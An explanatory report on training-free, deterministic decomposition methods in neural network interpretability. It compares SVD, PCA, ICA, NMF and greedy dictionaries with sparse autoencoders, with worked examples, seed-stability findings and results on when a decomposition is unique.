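# Training-free, deterministic decomposition methods in neural network interpretability

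## What is a training-free, deterministic decomposition?

Training-free, deterministic decomposition methods split a neural network's internals into simpler parts without training a second network. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines as the study of a network's inner computations to translate them into algorithms that people can understand. Some of the methods factor the network's weights, while others look for structure in the numbers the network produces as it runs. The standard tool for the same job is the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network trained by gradient descent, and most of the methods in this report began as attempts to do without it.

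Both "training-free" and "deterministic" are ambiguous. Researchers use "deterministic" for at least two properties, and a method can have one without the other.

### What there is to decompose

A neural network computes its output in a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a weight matrix (a grid of numbers learned in training), usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result to the next layer. The list of numbers at one layer for one input is called an activation. In a language model, each token (a word or piece of a word) has its own activation at every layer. Unlike the weights, which are the same for every input, activations change with every token.

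Most current language models are transformers. In a transformer the layers communicate through the residual stream, a running vector for each token to which every layer adds its output. The final vector is therefore a plain sum:

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_{l} (a_l + m_l)$$

Here $x_0$ is the token's starting vector. In layer $l$, attention adds $a_l$ and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds $m_l$. Attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP processes each token separately. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) start from this sum to decompose CLIP, a model that maps images and text into one shared space. They split attention into its heads. Each head has a value-output matrix, which determines what the head takes from one token's vector and adds to another's.

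That sum is already an exact decomposition, but its parts are too big to be much use, since a single head may deal with many concepts.

The obvious smaller part is the neuron, a single entry in a layer's activation, but some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* mentions neurons in vision models that fire on unrelated clusters such as "poetry" and "dice". The best-known explanation comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). Its experiments on small networks trained on synthetic data showed that a network can represent more features (roughly, concepts) than it has dimensions. The network does this through superposition, in which each feature gets a direction in activation space and the directions overlap.

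A plane, for instance, has at most two mutually perpendicular directions. It can represent three features along directions 120 degrees apart, but the reading along each direction then includes minus one half of the other two features' values. This interference rarely matters if the features are rarely active together.

Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, though. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that rotating a set of perpendicular feature directions away from the neuron axes also makes each neuron respond to several features, even though no two features overlap. A method that can only return perpendicular directions might undo such a rotation, but it can't separate directions that overlap.

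### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds an activation from a few entries of a large dictionary of directions. The dictionary is usually overcomplete, meaning that it has more directions than the activation has dimensions. In the version of Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, an encoder turns the activation $x$ into feature strengths, and a decoder adds up the corresponding directions $d_i$:

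$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or positive. Training adjusts $e_i$, $b_i$, $d_i$ and $c$ to make the following loss small, averaged over a great many activations:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The other one is a sparsity penalty, which makes every active feature cost something, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between the two. The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million features. On average fewer than 300 of them were active on a given token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. (A good score on the loss is no guarantee of meaning: the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that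 low training loss alone does not imply interpretability.)

The random seed determines the starting values of the encoder and decoder, and usually the order of the training data. Gradient descent then lowers the loss in small steps from those values. Because the loss has many local minima, a different seed can lead to a different dictionary.

### Two factorisations by hand

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as

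$$W = U S V^T$$

where the columns of $V$ are perpendicular input directions $v_i$, the columns of $U$ are perpendicular output directions $u_i$, and $S$ holds non-negative strengths $s_i$ on its diagonal. Multiplying a vector by $W$ then amounts to measuring how much of each $v_i$ it contains, scaling by $s_i$, and putting out that much of $u_i$. (Gentile and colleagues multiply from the other side, so in their notation $U$ and $V$ swap roles.)

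A small case shows the whole procedure. Take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^T W = \begin{pmatrix} 25 & 20 \\ 20 & 25 \end{pmatrix}$$

The input directions are the eigenvectors of $W^T W$, the directions which that matrix stretches without turning. It sends $(1,1)$ to $(45,45)$ and $(1,-1)$ to $(5,-5)$, so those are the two directions, with eigenvalues 45 and 5. The strengths are the square roots, about 6.71 and 2.24. For the output directions, apply $W$ itself: $(1,1)$ goes to $(3,9)$ and $(1,-1)$ goes to $(3,-1)$, which are perpendicular, as they should be. After scaling every direction to length one and multiplying out, the matrix falls into two pieces:

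$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 1.5 \\ 4.5 & 4.5 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & -1.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The squared entries of $W$ add up to 50, and the larger piece accounts for 45 of that. No other matrix with a single input and a single output direction comes closer to $W$. This is the Eckart–Young theorem, and *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD* sketches a proof.

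Principal component analysis (PCA) does much the same to activations. Subtract the mean activation, compute the covariance matrix $C = \frac{1}{n}\sum x x^T$, and take its eigenvectors. Suppose a layer with two neurons produced the four activations $(3,0)$, $(4,5)$, $(-3,0)$ and $(-4,-5)$. Their mean is zero, and

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 12.5 & 10 \\ 10 & 12.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvectors are again $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, with variances 22.5 and 2.5, so 90% of the variance lies along $(1,1)$. The directions match because the data are the rows of $W$ and their negatives, and PCA is an SVD of the table of centred activations.

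Neither calculation required a random seed. The only choice left is the sign, since $(-1,-1)$ works as well as $(1,1)$ if we also flip the matching output direction.

### Four properties that come apart

A method is *training-free* if it needs no gradient descent on an auxiliary model, though it may still fit something to data. It is *repeatable* if the same procedure on the same input gives the same output. It is *canonical* if its result depends only on the object being analyzed, and not on an arbitrary choice of seed, data order or coordinates (apart from harmless sign flips). It is *stable* if a small change in the data or weights produces only a small change in the result. In papers, "deterministic" often means repeatable, and a repeatable method need not be canonical.

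An SAE trained with a fixed seed can be reproducible without being canonical. If every random choice is pinned, a second run on the same hardware and software should produce the same dictionary. *Neural FOXP2* (2026) gives a dictionary-learning recipe that pins the initialisation scheme, the optimiser, the number of steps and the exact data split. The recipe also includes a report on stability across seeds, which is needed because pinning the settings only selects one of the possible dictionaries.

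By contrast, independent component analysis (ICA) can be training-free but is usually not deterministic. It looks for directions along which the distribution of activations is least Gaussian. The usual algorithm, FastICA, centres the data and rescales them so that every direction has the same variance, which leaves only a rotation to find. It then repeats an update rule until the rotation stops changing. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) fits ICA to one million activations per layer without a gradient-trained dictionary, so it counts as training-free. But common FastICA programs choose the starting point at random. Liu and Han also sample their tokens at random before fitting, though with a fixed seed.

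The iteration also doesn't always converge. On raw activations from the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, only 2 layers passed the strict convergence test. After Liu and Han rescaled each activation to length one, 8 did. There is some basis for calling this training, since an algorithm adjusts a matrix to improve a score. "Training-free" rules out only one particular technique, so a training-free method can still have a random start and a stopping rule.

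Greedy methods have a different problem because their results can depend on the order of the data. The method in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) processes activations one at a time. Each activation joins the region of the nearest stored example if it lies within a set distance, and otherwise becomes a new stored example. With the numbers 0, 1 and 2 and a distance of 1, the order 0, 1, 2 produces two regions, because 1 joins the region of 0 but 2 is too far from 0 and becomes a new stored example. The order 1, 0, 2 produces one region, because 0 and 2 are both close enough to join the region of 1. The method uses no random seed, so repeating it with the same order always gives the same result.

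Rumbelow says this dependence on order cannot be removed, and measures it. Across five shuffles of the stream, the top fifth of regions, ranked by a built-in reliability statistic, had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 to 0.83 with their counterparts in other runs, where 1 would mean identical directions. The bottom fifth had an average of 0.59 to 0.62.

Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, do use the word: they say that they construct their dictionary "deterministically". Their algorithm goes through the activations in batches, tries to rebuild each one from the dictionary so far, and adds the activation as a new entry if the error exceeds a threshold. Whether an activation gets in depends on what came before it. The algorithm also allows random sampling for the initial dictionary. So the claim holds in the sense of repeatable,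 given a fixed start and a fixed order, and fails in the sense of canonical. (Leask and colleagues also speak of "training" these dictionaries, although no gradient descent takes place. The vocabulary is loose in both directions.)

Stability is a separate matter again, and even the SVD can lack it. Consider

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1.01 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.01 \\ 0.01 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

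Corresponding entries of $A$ and $B$ differ by at most 0.01, but the singular directions of $A$ lie along the axes and those of $B$ lie along the diagonals. Each matrix's singular directions are unique up to sign, yet a tiny error in the weights could swap one set for the other.

Coordinates are the least obvious of the arbitrary choices. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that the residual stream's individual coordinates are special in practice, even though in theory one could rotate the whole stream and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's behaviour. The paper tentatively attributes this to the Adam optimiser, a common form of gradient descent that rescales each coordinate separately. A method that works coordinate by coordinate may therefore partly reflect how the model was trained.

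### Data, weights and derivatives

A method that works on weights can still need training or data, and Gentile and colleagues treat these as separate requirements. They class SAEs as needing both, TextSpan (an earlier method that matches the outputs of CLIP's heads to text descriptions) as training-free but dependent on a dataset, and their own SVD method as needing neither. This is true of the singular directions themselves, but the method describes each direction by running a greedy search over a list of candidate concepts, and a different list could give different descriptions.

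*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) is the counterexample. It decomposes every weight matrix of GPT-2 Small by training for 250,000 steps on 2 billion tokens.

Some training-free methods use gradients, which can cause confusion. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change with each parameter of the auxiliary model, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) instead takes a derivative of the trained network with respect to its input, for one prompt. It updates no parameters, so it needs no loss function or initial parameter values.

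The method freezes the nonlinear parts of the network at the values they take on that prompt. For example, these networks often use the function $x \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$. At $x = 2$, the sigmoid factor is about 0.88. Freezing it there turns the function into multiplication by 0.88, which gives the correct output of 1.76. At $x = 3$, the frozen version gives 2.64, while the true function gives 2.86. Golden does this throughout the network and obtains a set of matrices that reproduce the model's output vector for that prompt only, with a relative error of about one in a million at 32-bit precision. Many different matrices would send the same input to the same output, so the rule about what to freeze determines this particular set.

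The table sorts the methods into families by the input they need. "Data" here means a body of text or images that a researcher runs through the network to collect activations. The weight-factorisation row also includes *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, which applies the SVD to MLP weights of GPT-2 models.

| Family | Examples | Input | Where an arbitrary choice can enter |
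|---|---|---|---|
| Weight factorisation | SVD of attention heads (Gentile and colleagues); SVD of MLP weights (*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*) | Weights only | Signs; ties between equal strengths; coordinates |
| Activation statistics | PCA; ICA (Liu and Han) | Weights and data | Sample of data; for ICA, the random start |
| Greedy dictionaries | Exemplar Partitioning (Rumbelow); ITDA (Leask and colleagues) | Weights and data | Order of the data; threshold; initial dictionary |
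| Exact algebra | Frozen derivative (Golden) | Weights and one prompt | Which terms to freeze |

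## Why look for an alternative to trained dictionaries?

Much of the case for training-free methods is criticism of trained ones. One criticism is that an SAE's dictionary depends on the random seed used in training. This would matter little if the effect were small, and several groups have measured its size.

### Two seeds, two dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, so that only the starting weights differed. Their main test case was the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and was trained on 8 billion tokens of text. A latent is one entry in an SAE's dictionary, with its encoder vector $e_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$, and a "feature" is the concept a latent may represent. Most of these SAEs were TopK SAEs, which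 have no sparsity penalty and instead keep the $k$ largest strengths for each activation and set the rest to zero.

Latents come in no particular order, so latent 7 in one SAE may correspond to latent 20,000 in another. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder directions. Two latents counted as a shared feature only if both runs paired them and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

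In the Pythia pair, 42% of latents passed. An earlier blog post from EleutherAI, Paulo and Belrose's research group, reported 53% for the same layer and dictionary size, so these percentages are rough. In an SAE with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, only 30% passed.

The strict rule accounts for part of the gap. The EleutherAI post also reports results without the 0.7 requirement, where the encoder and decoder pairings only have to agree. Even then, more than 30% of latents had no counterpart in a Pythia SAE with 131,000 latents.

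The overlap between seeds fell as Paulo and Belrose added latents or raised $k$, and rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs, which use a sparsity penalty, agreed more than TopK SAEs even at the same level of sparsity. Earlier studies had found over 90% agreement between seeds on GPT-2, but they used ReLU SAEs with fewer latents. So the seed matters most for the large TopK dictionaries that researchers have tended to prefer because they reconstruct activations better.

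A shared seed can also hide the problem. Another group used Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs, and reported that features match well across the layers of Gemma 2. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed, and they suspect the good matches depend on that shared seed.

### Which latents come back

Comparing two SAEs shows how many latents recur, but not whether the same ones recur every time. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, identical except for the seed, with 16,384 latents each. For each latent $i$ in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a similar decoder direction:

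$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j \cos\left(d_i, d_j^{(k)}\right) \ge 0.7\right\}$$

The average was about 0.75, well above Paulo and Belrose's figures, probably because this rule does not use the encoder and the dictionaries are smaller. A latent is recurring here if $\hat{p}_i$ is at least 0.95 and non-recurring if it is at most 0.05 (Gerasimov and colleagues say "stable" and "unstable"). About 52% of latents were recurring, 10% were non-recurring, and 38% were in between.

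Gerasimov and colleagues then deleted latents to see which ones mattered. They deleted four non-recurring latents for every recurring one, because non-recurring latents fire less often (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44%). Deleting non-recurring latents barely reduced the variance that the SAE explained, and GPT-2's next-token predictions got only modestly worse when the resulting reconstruction was put back into the model. Deleting far fewer recurring latents did much more harm on both measures.

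This makes Paulo and Belrose's result much less worrying, since most of what the SAE captures about the model's ordinary behaviour recurs. The non-recurring latents also tend to be uninteresting. Automatic explanations of them mention substrings 39% of the time, against 11% for recurring latents. But average loss is a poor guide to anything rare. A latent for a dangerous topic that comes up once in a million tokens would barely affect it, yet an auditor might care about that latent most.

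Gerasimov and colleagues also argue that non-recurring latents are not simply noise. Suppose one SAE contains the three axis directions $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and another contains

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2,2,-1), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1,2,2), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2,-1,2)$$

Both sets consist of perpendicular unit vectors and span the same space, so they differ only in their choice of directions within it. The highest cosine similarity between a vector in one set and a vector in the other is $2/3$, so no vector counts as recurring under the 0.7 rule.

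To look for this in real SAEs, they applied the SVD to the non-recurring directions of one SAE and kept the strongest components. The resulting subspace also fitted the non-recurring directions of other SAEs well. They also built synthetic data in 32 dimensions, with 80 generic features and 20 more confined to a single plane. SAEs trained on these data recovered the 80 generic features almost perfectly with every seed, whereas the features in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time.

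The shared subspace in GPT-2 Small is fairly large, though. Its effective rank (roughly, the number of dimensions the directions use) is 59–65% of the model's 768 dimensions, or more than 450, compared with 80–81% for recurring latents. Some of the overlap is therefore automatic, because even a random subspace of that size would capture over half of the squared length of a typical vector. However, a simple classifier trained to spot non-recurring directions in one SAE worked about as well on the others, which supports the idea of a shared subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues claim only that this mechanism can produce instability, not that it explains every non-recurring latent.

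### Reconstruction converges first

A low reconstruction error is not evidence that the dictionary has converged. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Bright Liu compared the agreement between dictionaries trained from different seeds to the agreement between random dictionaries.

The baseline is needed because random directions agree partly by chance. In 128 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.09, but the best match among a thousand random candidates has a similarity of about 0.28. Liu derived the baseline from the statistics of such maxima, and its predictions were within 0.03% of the measured values.

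One test used a small 128-dimensional transformer trained on an algorithmic task modulo 113. The SAE's reconstruction loss levelled off by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data), when agreement between seeds was still no better than between random dictionaries. Agreement then rose for more than 1,000 epochs before levelling off at an average cosine similarity of 0.73, 2.44 times the baseline.

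Liu found the same separation in three Pythia models. In one layer of the largest, Pythia-410M, dictionaries of very different sizes all reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the baseline after enough training. A ratio higher than 2.44 doesn't necessarily mean greater similarity, because the baseline shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. In Pythia-410M's 1,024 dimensions, the baseline should be roughly 0.1, so 4.5 times the baseline is an average similarity of only about 0.5.

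The abstract of *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* describes short runs in which reconstruction appeared to have converged while decoder similarity was still within 1.5% of the random baseline. Longer training made the decoder directions more similar, but agreement about when the latents fire improved more slowly.

Agreement measured early in training can also make a dictionary look more reproducible than it turns out to be. Some training recipes restart latents that have stopped firing. In Liu's experiment, these restarts raised agreement to 0.888 by epoch 10, but agreement later fell below that of SAEs trained without restarts.

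### Dictionary size is another choice

Even if every seed gave the same dictionary, someone would still have to decide how many latents it should have. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) studies the effects of that choice. All three ITDA authors also worked on this paper. It defines "canonical" more strictly than we did earlier, requiring a set of units to be unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit splits into smaller ones. The singular directions of a matrix can be unique without being complete or atomic.

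Their test of completeness is SAE stitching, which moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Since an SAE's output is a sum over its latents, one can simply add another term:

$$\hat{x}_{\text{new}} = \hat{x}_{\text{small}} + f_j(x)\, d_j$$

Here $f_j$ and $d_j$ come from the larger SAE. The full procedure also blends the two SAEs' constant terms. If the reconstruction improves, latent $j$ supplies something the smaller SAE lacked, and Leask and colleagues call it a novel latent. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information and the sum now counts it twice. They call latent $j$ a reconstruction latent in this case, and it can replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE.

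Trying every combination would take too long, so they used a shortcut on GPT-2 Small, classing a latent in the larger SAE as novel if its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. They found 657 novel latents in the 1,536-latent SAE when comparing it with the 768-latent one. One fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE have a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error exceeds the larger one's by 0.77 on text where this latent fires and by 0.48 elsewhere.

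This shows that the smaller dictionary is incomplete, but it can't show that every dictionary is, because novel latents might stop appearing at some size. Leask and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 98,304 latents on GPT-2, and note that they did not study the very large ones Anthropic has trained.

Making the dictionary larger creates a different problem, because its latents can come to represent combinations of features instead of individual features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents can describe a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can have one latent for each combination, so it needs only one to describe the same square. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the nine, although they add no information and hide the fact that colour and shape are separate.

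To see whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. They took 49,152 directions from a GPT-2 SAE and reconstructed each from about 4 of 2,304 meta-latents. The direction for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. They then gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the meta-latents for one latent and asked it to pick that latent out of five. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

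Many latents in a large SAE are therefore not atomic. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance of the decoder directions, so a large part of "Einstein" remains after subtracting its components. Related concepts may also have similar directions without one being built from the others. And a meta-SAE has its own seed and dictionary size. Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose a size to suit the task, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist.

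### How far can training be repaired?

One reply accepts the disagreement and denies that it is a fault. Perhaps the network has more valid features than any one SAE can hold, and each seed samples a different subset. There is some support for this in the unmatched latents, many of which have good explanations. Paulo and Belrose found one that fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation predicted where it fires with 87% accuracy, yet its best partner in the other SAE had a similarity of just 0.10. (Good explanation scores are weak evidence, since SAEs trained on random networks can get them too.)

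If there were one finite list of features, though, adding more seeds should eventually give every latent a match in another SAE. With nine SAEs, about 35% of latents still appeared in only one. A curve that levels off above zero also fitted the decline in this share better than one that falls to zero, although nine seeds is not many to extrapolate from. Where seeds differ by a rotation, as in the earlier example, there is no finite list to sample from, because three dimensions contain infinitely many sets of three perpendicular directions.

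The simplest fix is to use a different kind of SAE. This table shows some of Gerasimov and colleagues' results on GPT-2 with 16,384 latents. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate firing threshold for each latent, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of $k$.

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Recurring | Non-recurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
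| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

ReLU almost eliminates non-recurring latents, but it leaves 16.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 10.8% for TopK at about the same number of active latents. JumpReLU seems to offer a better tradeoff, with about a third as many non-recurring latents as TopK and nearly as much variance explained.

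Another repair is to train several SAEs together with a penalty for dissimilar dictionaries. Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024) call this Mutual Feature Regularization in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*. The method also restarts any SAE with too many inactive latents. Its drawback is that you have to train several SAEs to get one. On GPT-2, reconstruction loss fell from 0.00160 to 0.00132 at $k = 6$ but rose from 0.00105 to 0.00114 at $k = 30$.

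Marks and colleagues don't report how well independent runs on GPT-2 agree, so it is hard to say how much reproducibility the method restores. Agreement within a jointly trained group isn't evidence of reproducibility, because the training penalizes disagreement. A proper test would train two such groups from different seeds and compare them. Agreement also doesn't guarantee correctness. In their synthetic data, where the true features are known, two ordinary SAEs shared a cluster of latents that closely matched each other but none of the true features.

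Archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues introduced in 2025, restrict the dictionary directly. As *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, every dictionary direction must lie in the convex hull of the activations, meaning that it is a weighted average of actual activations with no negative weights. Choi and colleagues credit this restriction with making dictionaries more consistent, but note that papers on consistency use such different settings that their gains are hard to compare. The restriction also makes dictionaries less expressive, because no average of the data can isolate one of two concepts that always occur together.

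Choi and colleagues' own method, ConSDL, computes the strengths without an encoder. Before each update to the dictionary, it solves a small optimisation problem for every activation, which takes many steps where a normal SAE needs only one pass through its encoder. On two vision models and two language models, ConSDL's dictionaries agreed 17.6% more between seeds than the average for six kinds of SAE, and its strengths agreed 35.9% more. The gains over the best of the six would be smaller.

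ConSDL also recovered the true dictionary almost perfectly in all 16 settings with synthetic data. In one of them, with about 12,000 directions, a TopK SAE's directions had an average similarity of only 0.18 to the true ones. Across methods and settings, agreement between seeds had a correlation of 0.90 with recovery. This correlation is probably the best evidence that agreement is worth pursuing, though real networks may not resemble the synthetic data.

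Another approach is to keep only the latents that recur across SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE, and far more of its latents were reproducible. This method again requires several SAEs, and the further training made some latents less reproducible.

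The remaining option is to train longer, which everyone agrees helps. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the share of non-recurring latents fell early in training, then leveled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of training data instead, and compared each SAE with one trained on 500 million tokens. For a variant of TopK on Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents that met Paulo and Belrose's rule rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million, although reconstruction at 5 million was already close to the reference. Even these shares may be inflated, because the runs may have started from the same weights. In two of the three matched pairs the paper gives as examples, from a ReLU SAE, the latent has the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely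 if the runs had started from different weights.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, an SAE trained on a random fraction of the activations learns the same dictionary as one trained on all of them. The proof assumes that training gets close to the lowest possible loss, and that every dictionary achieving that loss is the same apart from the order of its latents. More computation may help with the first assumption, but it can't make the second true, because that depends on the loss function and the activations.

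## When does a decomposition have only one answer?

Ghosh and colleagues had to assume that only one dictionary reaches the lowest loss. For simpler methods, mathematicians have worked out when such an assumption holds. The conditions vary considerably by method, and some are unlikely to hold for a neural network.

### The rotation problem

Many decomposition methods write a matrix $X$ as a product $AB$. If each column of $X$ is an activation, the columns of $A$ are directions and $B$ holds their strengths. But for any invertible matrix $R$,

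$$X = AB = (AR)(R^{-1}B)$$

so the columns of $AR$ are another set of directions that rebuild $X$ equally well. ($R$ can stretch and shear as well as rotate.) With ten directions, $R$ has a hundred entries to choose. A low reconstruction error therefore can't single out one set of directions, and a method needs some further condition that rules out most choices of $R$.

The SVD requires perpendicular directions on both sides. If the singular values are all different, this leaves only the sign flips. If two of them both equal $s$, their two pieces add up to $s\,UV^T$, where $U$ and $V$ have two columns each. For any 2×2 rotation $Q$,

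$$s\,UV^T = s\,(UQ)(VQ)^T$$

because $QQ^T$ is the identity. Any pair of perpendicular directions in that plane is then as good as any other. PCA has the same limitation when two variances are equal.

A decomposition can have only one answer and still fail to recover the concepts that generated the data. According to *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2022), the concepts must be uncorrelated, have unequal variances, and lie along perpendicular directions for PCA to recover them. The paper's motivating example is an image classifier that mistook a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern, because most training pictures of jack-o'-lanterns had dark backgrounds. Since darkness and jack-o'-lanterns are correlated in those pictures, PCA might return a unique set of directions, none of which isolates either concept.

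### Independence instead of right angles

ICA drops the requirement that directions be perpendicular. It assumes that each activation is a mixture $x = Az + \mu$ of independent sources $z_1, z_2, \ldots$ Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, proves the standard uniqueness result: if $A$ is square and invertible and at most one source is Gaussian, the sources and the columns of $A$ are unique up to order, sign and scale. (The offset $\mu$ can also absorb a constant shift in the sources.)

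Two coin flips show how independence helps. If each source is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, the data are the four points $(\pm 1, \pm 1)$. Their variance is the same in every direction, so PCA cannot determine the axes. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the points to $(\pm\sqrt{2}, 0)$ and $(0, \pm\sqrt{2})$, whose coordinates are still uncorrelated but no longer independent, since one is always zero when the other isn't. Requiring independence therefore distinguishes the original axes from the rotated ones.

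Testing for independence cannot identify the original axes of two or more Gaussian sources. The joint density of two independent Gaussians with equal variance depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotation leaves it unchanged and every pair of perpendicular axes gives independent coordinates. This ambiguity does not arise when only one source is Gaussian, because there is no second Gaussian to mix with it.

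Superposition doesn't rule out uniqueness either. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (2024) shows that if there are more sources than dimensions and none of the sources is Gaussian, the mixing matrix is unique up to the order and scale of its columns exactly when no two columns lie on the same line. FastICA can't recover the whole matrix in this case, because it returns at most as many directions as there are dimensions.

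The weak point is the assumption of independence. Leemann and Kirchhof's jack-o'-lantern example also violates it, as would most related concepts in a language model. Leemann and colleagues propose two methods for dependent concepts, which rely on the fact that small changes in different concepts often affect different pixels. Text has no obvious equivalent of pixels.

### Non-negative factors

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative entries in $A$ or $B$, so the parts can only add up and never cancel. It needs non-negative data, such as activations after a ReLU. The condition sounds strict, but it is usually too weak to give one answer. Consider

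$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = IX = XI$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Both products are valid factorisations. In the first, the directions are the two axes, and in the second they are $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$. Many other pairs work too: the directions can be any two arrows in the positive quadrant with the data between them.

Only one choice of directions remains if the data include points on both axes, because the directions must then lie along those axes. *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017) reviews the general versions of this condition. One is separability, which requires each part to occur alone in at least one sample. Separability isn't sufficient. In the factorisation $XI$, for example, each sample contains a single part, yet other factorisations exist. The early uniqueness theorems also required a pattern of zeros in the parts, which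 $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$ lack. Later theorems replace separability with a weaker condition, which requires the samples to spread widely but doesn't require any sample to contain only one part.

Uniqueness can also be partial. If some data points lie on one axis but none lie on the other, the first axis must be one of the two directions, while the other direction can vary. *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) studies conditions that determine some parts of the factorization without determining all of them.

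### Sparse codes

Sparse coding assumes that each activation uses at most $k$ of the $m$ directions in a dictionary. This is the assumption behind TopK SAEs, and it rules out most choices of $R$ because mixing the directions usually makes the codes less sparse.

*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) proves that the dictionary is unique up to order and scale if different codes with at most $k$ active entries always produce different activations (the spark condition) and the data is varied enough. With noisy data, the recovered directions are off by at most a constant times the noise. If the fitted dictionary is larger than the true one, the guarantee covers only some of the true directions.

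The spark condition is easy to meet in principle. Almost every dictionary satisfies it when activations have at least $2k$ dimensions, and GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions are plenty for $k = 64$. (Checking a particular dictionary is another matter, since the problem is NP-hard.) The data requirement is much harder to meet. The number of samples that suffices is

$$N = m(k-1)\binom{m}{k} + m$$

For six directions and $k = 2$, this comes to 96 samples. An earlier theorem, in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011), used $k\binom{m}{k}^2$, which gives 450. For an SAE with 16,384 latents and $k = 64$, even the newer formula gives more than $10^{186}$. That many samples is sufficient but not necessary, so fewer may well be enough in practice, but nobody can use this count to certify a real SAE.

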